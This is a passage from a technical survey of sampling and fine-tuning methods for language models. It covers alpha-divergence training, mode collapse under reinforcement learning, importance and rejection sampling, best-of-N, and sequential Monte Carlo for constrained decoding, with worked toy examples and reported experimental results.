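Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, come from a separate line of work. They train a model q to satisfy the equation log Z + log q(x) = log(p0(x)φ(x)), which holds for every text x when q matches the target. One can learn log Z as an extra parameter and penalise the squared difference between the two sides. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way in 2023, for tasks such as filling in the missing middle of a story. The main advantage is that the training texts can come from anywhere, including old samples or another model. When they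 all come from q, the average gradient is twice that of the reverse KL, so the method protects against collapse no better than the reverse KL does. FlowRL, a 2025 method based on GFlowNets, collapsed in one of the comparisons below.

### Trading accuracy against coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues apply this machinery to reasoning. They train towards the filtered model with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL:

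D(q‖σ) = [1 − Σ q(x)^α σ(x)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

This α has nothing to do with the exponent of the power distribution. As α approaches 0 the divergence becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. Up to a constant factor, the update weights each text by (σ(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1. For the nearly collapsed toy model the weights are:

| Text | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
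| AB (passes, now rare) | 43.4 | 5.67 | 0.004 |
| BB (passes, overused) | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.0005 |
| AA or BA (fails) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the two passing texts get almost equal weights, as they would under plain reward maximisation. At low α, the rare one gets far more weight than the other. Without a limit on these weights, training became unstable when α was 0.5 or less, so Kruszewski and colleagues capped them at 10.

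They also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If v is the share of q's texts that pass and q₊ is q restricted to passing texts, then

D(q‖σ) = (1 − v^α)/(α(1 − α)) + v^α D(q₊‖σ)

The first part depends only on how often the model fails, and the second matters only if the passing texts appear in the wrong proportions. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite, so avoiding failures dominates the objective.

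The experiments used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Training took 200 steps on about 10,000 problems, and the test set had another 200 problems. The GRPO runs omitted the usual division by the standard deviation.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
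| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising α increases accuracy but reduces coverage. The base model overtook GRPO once each had 16 attempts per problem, and in one example GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. GRPO's proofs also used a narrower set of lemmas. The entropy of lemma choices was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO.

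The differences in coverage are modest. Half a percentage point is one theorem on the 200-problem test set, so α = 0.25 solved four more theorems than the base model and 15 more than GRPO. The most impressive result is at α = 0.96, which matched GRPO's accuracy to within half a point and solved ten more theorems than GRPO. But pass@256 was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, so some of that lead is probably luck. A version of GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs reached 67.7% accuracy and 86.0% pass@256, about the same as α = 0.9. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model on one kind of task.

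The results are also hard to attribute to the choice of divergence alone. The main GRPO run had no KL penalty and so no target distribution, and the run with β = 0.1 ended close to the low-α models. At β = 0.1 the tilt is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the tilted model would prove even a theorem that the base model proves once in a hundred attempts 99.6% of the time. The trained model's average was 60.7%. Either training stopped far short of the optimum or the penalty as implemented was much stronger than the one in J. In both cases, the table shows the models after 200 steps, and these models may be some way from the minimum of each divergence.

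### Is the expected reward itself to blame?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble starts earlier, with the decision to maximise average reward. They study a model that picks one of a fixed list of outcomes and has a separate adjustable score for each. Under exact gradient ascent,

d/dt log(q(x)/q(y)) = q(x)a(x) − q(y)a(y)

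where a(x) is the reward of x minus the current average reward. The factor q(x) appears because training reinforces an outcome each time the model samples it. If two outcomes both pass, the likelier one gets the larger boost, becomes likelier still and gets a larger boost again.

We can solve this exactly for the toy model's four texts. BB starts 1.25 times as likely as AB, and this ratio grows to 3.5 by the time the pass rate reaches 93%, 11 at 99%, and 26 at 99.8%. The calculation has no sampling noise and puts no limit on what the model can represent.

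The paper overstates the result in two ways. First, it claims that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. But for two passing texts, the right-hand side equals the failure rate times q(x) − q(y), so the drift slows as the model stops failing. Second, it claims that KL penalties only delay collapse. But the equation covers only the expected reward, and adding a penalty changes it. An overused text's penalised reward falls, and the drift stops only when all texts have the same penalised reward, which happens at the tilted model.

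Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the factor q(x), so the model settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, every correct outcome ends up equally likely. This target differs from the filtered model because it ignores the base model's probabilities. AB and BB would get 50% each, instead of the filtered model's 44% and 56%. Equal probabilities suit a search for all hypotheses that fit some data, but they suit open-ended writing much less, because many acceptable texts are odd. Adding a KL penalty pulls the result back towards the base model.

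Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of correct answers, and measured what fraction of those answers the model found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
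| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than those in the theorem-proving experiment, but they depend on the set-up. The 43.9% on causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated probabilities, and with groups of four the method found only 17.6%. The method also requires outcomes that repeat within a group. If every sample is different, as long free-form texts nearly always are, each has the same estimated frequency and the scaling doesn't change their relative rewards.

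### Noise, and targets that narrow by themselves

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, start from the observation that an ideal step of reinforcement learning preserves diversity among passing texts. If the new model has to stay near the current one, the best update multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. But real updates rely on small samples, which introduce errors, and these accumulate because each step starts from the model produced by the previous step.

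Suppose two correct answers each have probability 50%, and a noisy update moves them to 60% and 40%, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever one gains. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way whenever entropy is concave along the path of the update. When they tested this by rewarding every text equally, entropy declined even though the average gradient was zero. They then gave every text a reward of −1, which penalises common texts most often and should spread probability across more texts. The theory predicts that a few sharp drops in entropy will outweigh the many small rises, and such drops appeared.

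They also show that a fall in total entropy is poor evidence of lost diversity. Wrong answers had several times the entropy of right ones, so a model that becomes more accurate loses entropy even if its correct answers stay as varied as before. Their alternative penalty applies only to the relative probabilities of correct answers. It penalises the difference between each correct answer's log-probability gain over the base model and the average gain of the correct answers in the same group. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on the MATH dataset, this penalty at a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty at 0.3, and accuracy was higher throughout.

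Sometimes the target is narrower than the filtered model. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum, which multiplies p0(x) by a factor that grows with how much more likely x becomes after the model sees a typical correct answer. Common answers are more similar to the typical one, so they gain more. Suppose two correct answers start in the ratio 2 to 1, and seeing examples multiplies the first's probability by 3 and the second's by 1.5. Without a KL penalty, the optimum has them at 4 to 1. On a path-finding task with Qwen3-1.7B, self-distilled models had good pass@1 but gained little from extra attempts, and they solved none of the test graphs in which some of the easier routes had been cut.

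### Which explanation does the evidence favour?

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, Sinha and colleagues to the expected reward, and Huang, Yan and colleagues partly to noise. Small experiments show that none of these is the only cause. Dymetman, a co-author of the theorem-proving paper, found that a bigram model collapsed even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't necessary for collapse. He then removed the restriction on the network so that it could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the base model with a small β still collapsed, so a limited network isn't necessary either. The pull towards a higher pass rate was so strong early in training that the model reached a near-deterministic solution first. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β largely prevented this. The strong early pull fits the feedback loop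 that Sinha and colleagues describe, but that loop can't explain why entropy fell when all texts had the same reward, since every a(x) is then zero.

The papers disagree most directly about whether the KL penalty preserves diversity. Sinha and colleagues expect it to fail eventually. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO covered both regions at every positive β they tried. The theorem prover trained with β = 0.1 also kept its coverage, but the GRPO runs on HypoSpace missed most of the correct answers despite a KL penalty. The penalty should work in principle, since the optimum of J keeps every correct answer in proportion, but its success in practice depends on β, the network and where training starts.

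It is still unclear how much the choice of divergence matters in large models. It could change the final model or only the path training takes to reach it. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this in future work by starting training at a low α and raising it gradually. If the resulting model covers more problems than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters. If not, the network's limits at high α are the likelier explanation for its coverage.

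## What do rejection sampling, importance sampling and best-of-N achieve, and at what cost?

Training can stop short of the target distribution or collapse on the way to it. Rejection sampling, importance sampling and best-of-N instead leave the model's weights unchanged, draw finished texts from the model, and then correct the result. They require only a way to draw and score texts, but they can need a great many texts.

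### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws texts from the base model, keeping each text x with probability φ(x)/M, until it keeps one. M must be at least the highest potential. The chance of drawing x and keeping it is p0(x)φ(x)/M, which is proportional to σ(x), so the text it keeps is an exact sample from the target.

Each draw is accepted with probability Z/M, so the method needs M/Z draws on average. For a pass-or-fail test, M is 1, so the toy model needs an average of 1/0.18 = 5.6 draws to produce a text ending in B. For the tilted model with a potential of 9 for texts ending in B, M is 9 and Z is 2.44, so the average is 3.7 draws. With the smallest permissible M, the average equals the largest value of σ(x)/p0(x), which is the largest factor by which the target raises any text's probability. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this maximum the sequence-level coverage coefficient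 in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

The number of draws needed varies from run to run. In about 2% of runs, the toy model's first 20 draws all fail. A program that then returns the next draw unchecked no longer samples exactly from the target, but its total variation distance from the target is at most about 2%. Every additional 20 checked draws divide that limit by about 50.

Rejection sampling needs fewer draws with a better proposal q. It draws x from q and keeps it with probability p0(x)φ(x)/(M q(x)), where M is now at least the largest value of p0(x)φ(x)/q(x). The shortcut from the first section, which forbids A in second place, produces AB 80% of the time and BB 20%. Keeping every BB and one in five ABs restores the correct split of 44% AB to 56% BB, and takes an average of 2.8 draws per accepted text instead of 5.6. If a proposal never produces AB, no number of draws can restore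 the correct split.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives it a weight, w(x) = p0(x)φ(x)/q(x). When the base model is the proposal, the weight is just φ(x). The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. To estimate the target's average of some quantity f, such as the share of texts that mention women, one computes

Σ w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

over the n draws. This is the self-normalised estimate, in which Z cancels.

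The same weights can select a single text to show a user. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this procedure, which draws n texts from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). The result is biased for any finite n, and with one draw it is the same as sampling from the base model. For the tilted toy model, the table compares the share of texts ending in B under this procedure and under best-of-N, which returns the draw with the highest reward and breaks ties at random.

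| Draws | Weighted choice | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 29.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 95.8% |
| No limit | 66.4% | 100% |

As the number of draws n grows, the weighted choice approaches the target, while best-of-N overshoots it and moves further away. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the forward KL from the tilted model to the weighted choice is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. For the toy model V is 1.59, so the bound at 16 draws is 0.095 nats. The paper also claims that this 1/n rate is the best possible, citing a two-outcome example where it says the divergence equals V/n. The toy model is such an example, and its divergence at 16 draws is 0.006 nats, which is within the bound but contradicts the claim that the bound is sharp.

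Unequal weights waste draws, and the usual measure of this waste is the effective sample size, (Σ w)²/Σ w². It equals the number of draws, n, when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For large n it is close to n/(1 + V). A hundred draws from the base model have an effective sample size of about 39 when the target is the tilted toy model and 18 when it is the filtered one. V is also the χ² divergence of the target from the proposal, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds that guarantee accurate estimates of bounded quantities once n is much larger than 1 + V.

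A high effective sample size can be misleading because it is calculated from the same draws it is meant to assess. Suppose one base-model text in a thousand passes a test, and the target multiplies the probability of each passing text by e¹⁰ before normalizing, so that 96% of the target's texts pass. A hundred draws from the base model will contain no passing text 90% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 100, the maximum.

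### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the method needs roughly exp(KL(σ‖q)) draws. A target 10 nats from the proposal needs about 22,000 draws, and each further nat multiplies this by 2.7. With exp(KL + t) draws, the average error shrinks as t grows, at a rate of e^(−t/4), as long as the log of σ(x)/q(x) rarely rises far above its mean. With exp(KL − t) draws, the method gets some quantities badly wrong. One is the share of texts whose ratio is unusually low for the target. The self-normalised estimate of this share will probably be 100%, even though the true share may be tiny, because the sample contains only such texts.

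This divergence is the forward KL, which explains why a collapsed model makes a poor proposal. It also gives a lower estimate of the sampling needed than the variance does. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin tosses. Suppose the base model tosses a fair coin for each of 100 tokens, and the target uses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The table compares three measures of how much sampling is needed for this example and the toy model.

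| Measure | Filtered toy model | Tilted toy model | 100 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(KL): draws at which importance sampling starts to work | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3,700 |
| Average of σ/p0 under the target: draws per effective sample | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 million |
| Largest σ/p0: draws per exact sample by rejection | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The three measures always come in this order. They are equal for a filtered model because every text that passes the filter has the same ratio, 1/Z. They differ enormously in the coin example. The average ratio depends mostly on texts with about 84 heads, which the target seldom produces, and the largest ratio belongs to the single text with 100 heads. An estimate can therefore be good for most purposes with far fewer samples than the variance formula implies.

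The figure of 3,700 draws is rough. The log ratio in this example has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the number needed could be about 50 times larger or smaller. Accuracy may also improve slowly above the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, notes that the theorem's error bound falls only as the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws. The true error may fall faster, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bound tight.

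### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the simplest of these methods and has no β. If no two texts have the same reward, it returns x with probability

F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N

where F(x) is the probability that a base-model text scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. For x to win, all N draws must score no higher than x and at least one must be x itself. No text becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base model.

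Many papers report the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, or 480δ for N = 16. The error is negligible for long free-form replies but can be large for short answers.

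Whether best-of-N resembles the tilted model depends on the rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward and random tie-breaking, the two families are identical, since both change only the share of passing texts. On the toy model, best-of-4 equals the tilted model with β = 0.59, and best-of-16 equals the one with β = 0.22. However, the β that matches a given N varies between prompts because the pass rate does.

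With finer rewards, best-of-N and the tilted model usually differ, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the texts, while the tilted model also uses the gaps between their rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 produces the middle output half the time and has an average reward of 0.24. The tilted model at the same KL from the base produces it 19% of the time and has an average reward of 0.32.

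*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives when best-of-N and the tilted model agree exactly for rewards without ties. Best-of-N multiplies the base density by N F^(N−1), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the reward under the base model, and the tilted model multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. These factors are equal only if F is exponential in the reward, up to some maximum b. The shortfall b − r must then follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1), and there is no reason to expect this of real reward models.

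Agreement between best-of-N and the tilted model is easier to prove for very long texts. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assume that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They show that best-of-N approaches the tilted model as texts lengthen, if N is the exponential of the permitted KL. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, and to rewards that add up locally. In their theorem the divergence per token vanishes, but the total may still grow. The required N is also large for long texts. If the permitted KL is 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws.

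### Coverage and imperfect rewards

These results assume that the reward measures what the developer wants. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the developer cares about a true reward but can only compute a reward model's estimate of it. A method's regret is the amount by which the average true reward of its output falls short of that of some better model π*. The regret depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on texts from the base model, and on the coverage C, which is the average of π*(x)/p0(x) over texts from π*. C is the middle measure in the table above, with π* in place of σ, and it is large when the base model rarely produces the texts that π* produces.

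They prove that no method limited to drawing and scoring texts can guarantee a regret below √C ε/4. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about

C/N + √N ε

ignoring constants and logarithms. More draws make it likelier that a good text is among them, but they also turn up more texts that the reward model overrates, a problem that a later section covers. The best choice of N leaves a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for √C ε. A matching lower bound shows that best-of-N cannot do better in general. It does reach the lower rate if the largest ratio of π* to p0 is small, and not just the average.

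Their corrected algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from a different target:

p0(x) × max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

Here r is the reward model's score, β is the weight on a χ² penalty instead of a KL penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws N texts, solves for the λ that makes their average weight 1, and runs rejection sampling with these weights. Since the weight grows linearly with the reward, this needs on the order of 1/β draws, while rejection sampling from the tilted model can need up to exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 10 draws compared with 22,000, though the second figure applies only when high-reward texts are very rare. The regret matches the lower bound up to a constant if the developer chooses β well, and the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

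In experiments, the new algorithm outperformed best-of-N mainly when the reward model was poor. Huang and colleagues gave the small model Phi-3-Mini 8,192 draws per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the new algorithm with a tuned β raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the algorithm's advantage doesn't show when answers are simply right or wrong, because the average and largest ratios are then the same.

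Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring performance differently. They measure how often the output beats a base-model text under the true reward, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two base-model texts wrongly. On this win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the χ² algorithm can be much worse. The win rate suits chatbots, whose reward models are trained on comparisons, but it ignores how bad a losing answer is. Too large an N still does harm, so they propose drawing N texts and returning a random one from the top N/M, though the developer still has to choose M. As N grows, this method approaches a filtered model that accepts only texts scoring in the base model's top 1/M, and extra draws no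 longer push the output further from the base model.

Another follow-up, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), makes the reward model's scores more pessimistic. In tests with up to 512 draws, this adjustment was about as stable alone as with χ² sampling, which suggests that the scores mattered more than the sampling rule.

None of these methods can return text that the base model never produces. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that whether best-of-N can succeed depends more on coverage than on the usual pretraining loss, and that next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the loss.

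### The cost of long texts

Whole-text methods become impractical as texts get longer, because small changes in probability at each token multiply. In the coin example, the target makes heads 1.4 times as likely on each toss, which makes 100 heads in a row 4 × 10¹⁴ times as likely. Doubling the length squares every figure in that column, so importance sampling needs 3,700 draws for 100 tosses and 14 million for 200.

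Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the whole-text ratio can reach 2^H for a text of H steps even when the ratio at each step is only 2. Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits and only the string of 20 ones passes. Rejection sampling on whole texts needs about a million attempts on average, while rejecting each wrong bit as soon as it appears takes two attempts per bit, or 40 in all.

The saving is smaller for short texts. On the filtered toy model, exact step-by-step rejection uses 8.3 tokens on average, against 11.1 for rejecting whole texts. A single step's ratio can exceed the largest whole-text ratio, contrary to what Rohatgi and colleagues state. For example, B after an opening A has a ratio of 10, while the largest whole-text ratio is 5.6.

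A sampler that works step by step needs the average potential of each partial text's completions, as the first section showed. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that with exact averages, sampling from the tilted model takes time proportional to the length of the text. Practical methods have to estimate the averages, and many extend several partial texts at once and drop the least promising.

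## How does sequential Monte Carlo steer a text while it is being written?

Programs often need a language model's output to follow a rule. A common method is to set the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero before the model picks each token, and rescale the rest. Researchers call this token masking, or locally constrained decoding. It takes little compute and produces a single text, but it samples from the wrong distribution. In the toy model from the first section, it produces AB 80% of the time and BB 20%, instead of 44.4% and 55.6%.

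The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes five random bits under the rule that a string starting with 0 may contain only 0s. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. Masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first bit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the rest to be 0.

Masking can also lead ordinary prose into dead ends. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, one continuation was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg...". The fragment "mortg" has five letters, so the mask allowed it, but the model could not finish the word "mortgage" without breaking the limit.

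### Weighting by what the mask removed

Weighting each text by how much probability the mask left at each step can correct the distortion. In the toy model, the mask leaves 10% of the probability after A and 50% after B. Suppose ten texts are in progress, eight starting with A and two with B. After masking, they become eight ABs with a weight of 0.1 each and two BBs with a weight of 0.5 each. The total weight is 0.8 for AB and 1.0 for BB, so picking one text in proportion to its weight gives AB with probability 0.8/1.8 = 44.4%, as required. The average weight is 1.8/10 = 0.18, which is Z.

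A real run won't always split eight to two, which leaves some bias. Averaged over all possible splits, the procedure returns AB 50.4% of the time with ten texts and 45.0% with 100. With one text, the weight has no effect and the procedure is the same as plain masking.

### The algorithm

The procedure so far is importance sampling with the masked model as the proposal. Sequential Monte Carlo also uses the weights while the texts are still unfinished. It starts with N empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1, and repeats three steps until every particle has ended:

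1. Extend: draw the next token of each unfinished particle from the proposal q.
2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by the factor below.
3. Resample, if the weights have become too unequal: draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.

The factor in the second step is

p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × ψ(x₁ … xₜ) / ψ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

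Here ψ scores partial texts. It is 1 for the empty text, equals φ for a finished one, and must not be zero for any partial text that could still lead to an acceptable result. For a simple rule, ψ can be 1 until the text breaks the rule and 0 afterwards. If q is the masked model, the factor is then the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the tokens the mask allows, as in the toy example.

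When these factors are multiplied along a whole text, each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the scores cancel and leave p0(x)φ(x)/q(x), the ordinary importance weight. The intermediate scores therefore don't change the distribution that the particles approach as N grows, but they affect which particles survive and so how many are needed.

The choice of proposal also affects efficiency. Lew and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a rule. One draws from the base model and gives texts that break it a weight of zero, and the other draws from the masked model and weights by the probability left after masking. Both have the same target, but with ten particles in the toy model, the first leaves no valid text in 14% of runs, while the second always leaves ten valid texts. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing proposals and scores that make the weights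 vary as little as possible. The best score for a partial text is the average potential of its completions. A later section shows how to learn this score.

Implementations usually resample only when the effective sample size, the measure of unequal weights from the previous section, falls below a threshold. Some set the threshold at a third of N and others at 90% of N. The eight ABs and two BBs have an effective sample size of 5.6 out of 10, so only implementations with the 90% threshold would resample them.

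After the last step, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, as in importance sampling, even with resampling. A later section uses the logarithm of this estimate to bound the distance from the target.

### What resampling gains and loses

In the previous section's example, a string of 20 random bits passes only if every bit is 1. Ten independent draws include a passing string in about one run in 100,000. With ten particles and resampling after every bit, sequential Monte Carlo replaces the particles that drew a 0 with copies of those that drew a 1. A run then fails only if all ten particles draw a 0 at the same step, which happens in about 2% of runs.

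Without resampling, each step multiplies the weights by further factors, so after enough steps one particle usually has nearly all the weight and the computation spent on the others is wasted. Resampling makes the weights equal again by copying particles, but the copies share all the text written so far. Resampling ten equally weighted particles once leaves only 6.5 distinct ones on average. With resampling at every token, all ten will typically descend from a single particle within about 20 tokens, even when no particle is better than another.

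The effective sample size doesn't measure this loss of ancestry. Just after resampling, it equals N, its maximum, even if all N particles are identical. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) shows this mismatch in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Shared ancestry may be harmless if the user wants one good answer. It matters more if the user wants varied texts, or if the score for partial texts is unreliable early on, because resampling can't bring back a beginning it has dropped.

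Lew and colleagues reduce the copying by extending each unfinished particle several times and then choosing N different particles from the larger set. They adjust the weights so the estimate of Z stays unbiased. Their system also stores the neural network's intermediate results for beginnings the particles share, so the network processes each one only once.

They say the method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also extends several texts in parallel but keeps the most probable ones. With a large beam, this led LLaMA-7b to complete "The Fed says" with the single word "no". That completion has a probability of about 1 in 125,000, but every long completion is even less likely because so many of them share the remaining probability.

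### Constraints on code, queries and molecules

The 2023 paper was a workshop abstract with small demonstrations. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four tasks: writing Python for data analysis, translating questions into SQL database queries, stating a planning problem's goal in a formal language, and generating drug-like molecules as strings of symbols.

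The system divides the potential into a part that is fast to compute and a part that is slow. The fast part is a grammar, which a program can check against the whole vocabulary, so the system uses it in the mask. The slow part might run the code written so far or simulate a plan. Doing this for every possible next token would take too long, so the system checks only the tokens it has drawn and uses the results in the particle weights. For Python, it extends particles by a whole line before comparing them, because a half-written line cannot run.

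The table shows what each component contributed in tests with ten particles and Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The molecule column gives an average drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 0.032 | 22.4% |
| Grammar mask | 4.6% | 0.031 | 25.0% |
| Mask and weights | 3.7% | 0.041 | 30.1% |
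| Mask, weights and resampling | 5.2% | 0.050 | 30.2% |
| Mask, with expensive check at the end | 8.7% | 0.119 | 29.9% |
| Mask, weights and expensive check at the end | 7.9% | 0.122 | 34.8% |
| All components | 12.5% | 0.517 | 34.8% |

The most useful component depends on the task. For SQL, correcting the mask's distortion added about five points and resampling added nothing. For molecules, resampling made a large difference, but only with the compute-heavy check, which can detect an impossible molecule before it is complete. The grammar alone gave resampling little information to act on.

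With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method raised accuracy from 6.3% to 41.9% on planning goals and from 53.1% to 62.0% on SQL, and the molecule score from 0.132 to 0.577. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised accuracy on Python from 21.3% to 40.7%. On every task except SQL, the smaller model with the full method beat a model about eight times its size without it. The larger model had no checkers, so its lower scores reflect their absence as much as the absence of sequential Monte Carlo.

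Loula and colleagues tested whether getting closer to the target makes the output more accurate. For each method they estimated log Z − KL(q‖σ), where a higher value means a smaller reverse KL. Because log Z differs between problems, they could compare methods only within a problem, so they ran each method 100 times on one typical problem per task. Uncorrected masking was clearly further from the target on all four. Weight correction reduced the distance to the target most on SQL, where it also improved accuracy most. Resampling brought the output closer to the target on Python and planning goals and raised accuracy on both.

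Molecules don't fit this pattern, because resampling raised their scores without significantly changing the estimated closeness. Four problems are also weak evidence for a general claim. Loula and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the weights with correctness across whole test sets. The correlation was about 0.8 for planning goals, molecules and SQL, but only 0.37 for Python. The Python check catches programs that crash, but a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer.

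On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as importance sampling with ten times as many particles. Resampling took negligible time, and the slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. These figures don't include the extra computation needed to write ten texts instead of one.

### Checking fewer tokens

Masking can also be slow, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and only some kinds of rule, such as grammars, have fast methods for checking every token. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a sampler that avoids checking the whole vocabulary. It draws a token from the model and checks it. If the token breaks the rule, the sampler removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the distribution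 that full masking would give.

Sequential Monte Carlo needs the total probability of all allowed tokens as a weight, but the sampler never computes this sum. Instead, it estimates the sum by continuing to draw until it accepts a second token. If R is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number it rejected in total, the estimate is (1 − R)/(n + 1).

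In the toy model after an opening A, the correct value is 0.1. In 90% of cases, the sampler draws A first, rejects it and then accepts B twice, which gives an estimate of (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05. In 9% of cases, it accepts B first and then rejects an A, which gives 0.5. In the remaining 1%, it accepts B twice in a row, which gives 1. The average is therefore 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1. Single estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo remains valid as long as the estimates are unbiased.

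Full masking was practical on only one of the five tasks that Lipkin and colleagues tested, matching complicated text patterns. It took 6.91 seconds per text, while the new sampler took 0.13 seconds and was equally accurate within the margin of error. The sampler usually checked only two or three tokens per step, because a good model seldom gives much probability to tokens that break the rule. It checks more when the model gives those tokens more probability.

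The next table gives scores and seconds per problem with Llama 3.1 8B. The middle method draws from the unmasked model and uses the rule only to eliminate particles. JSON is a standard data format.

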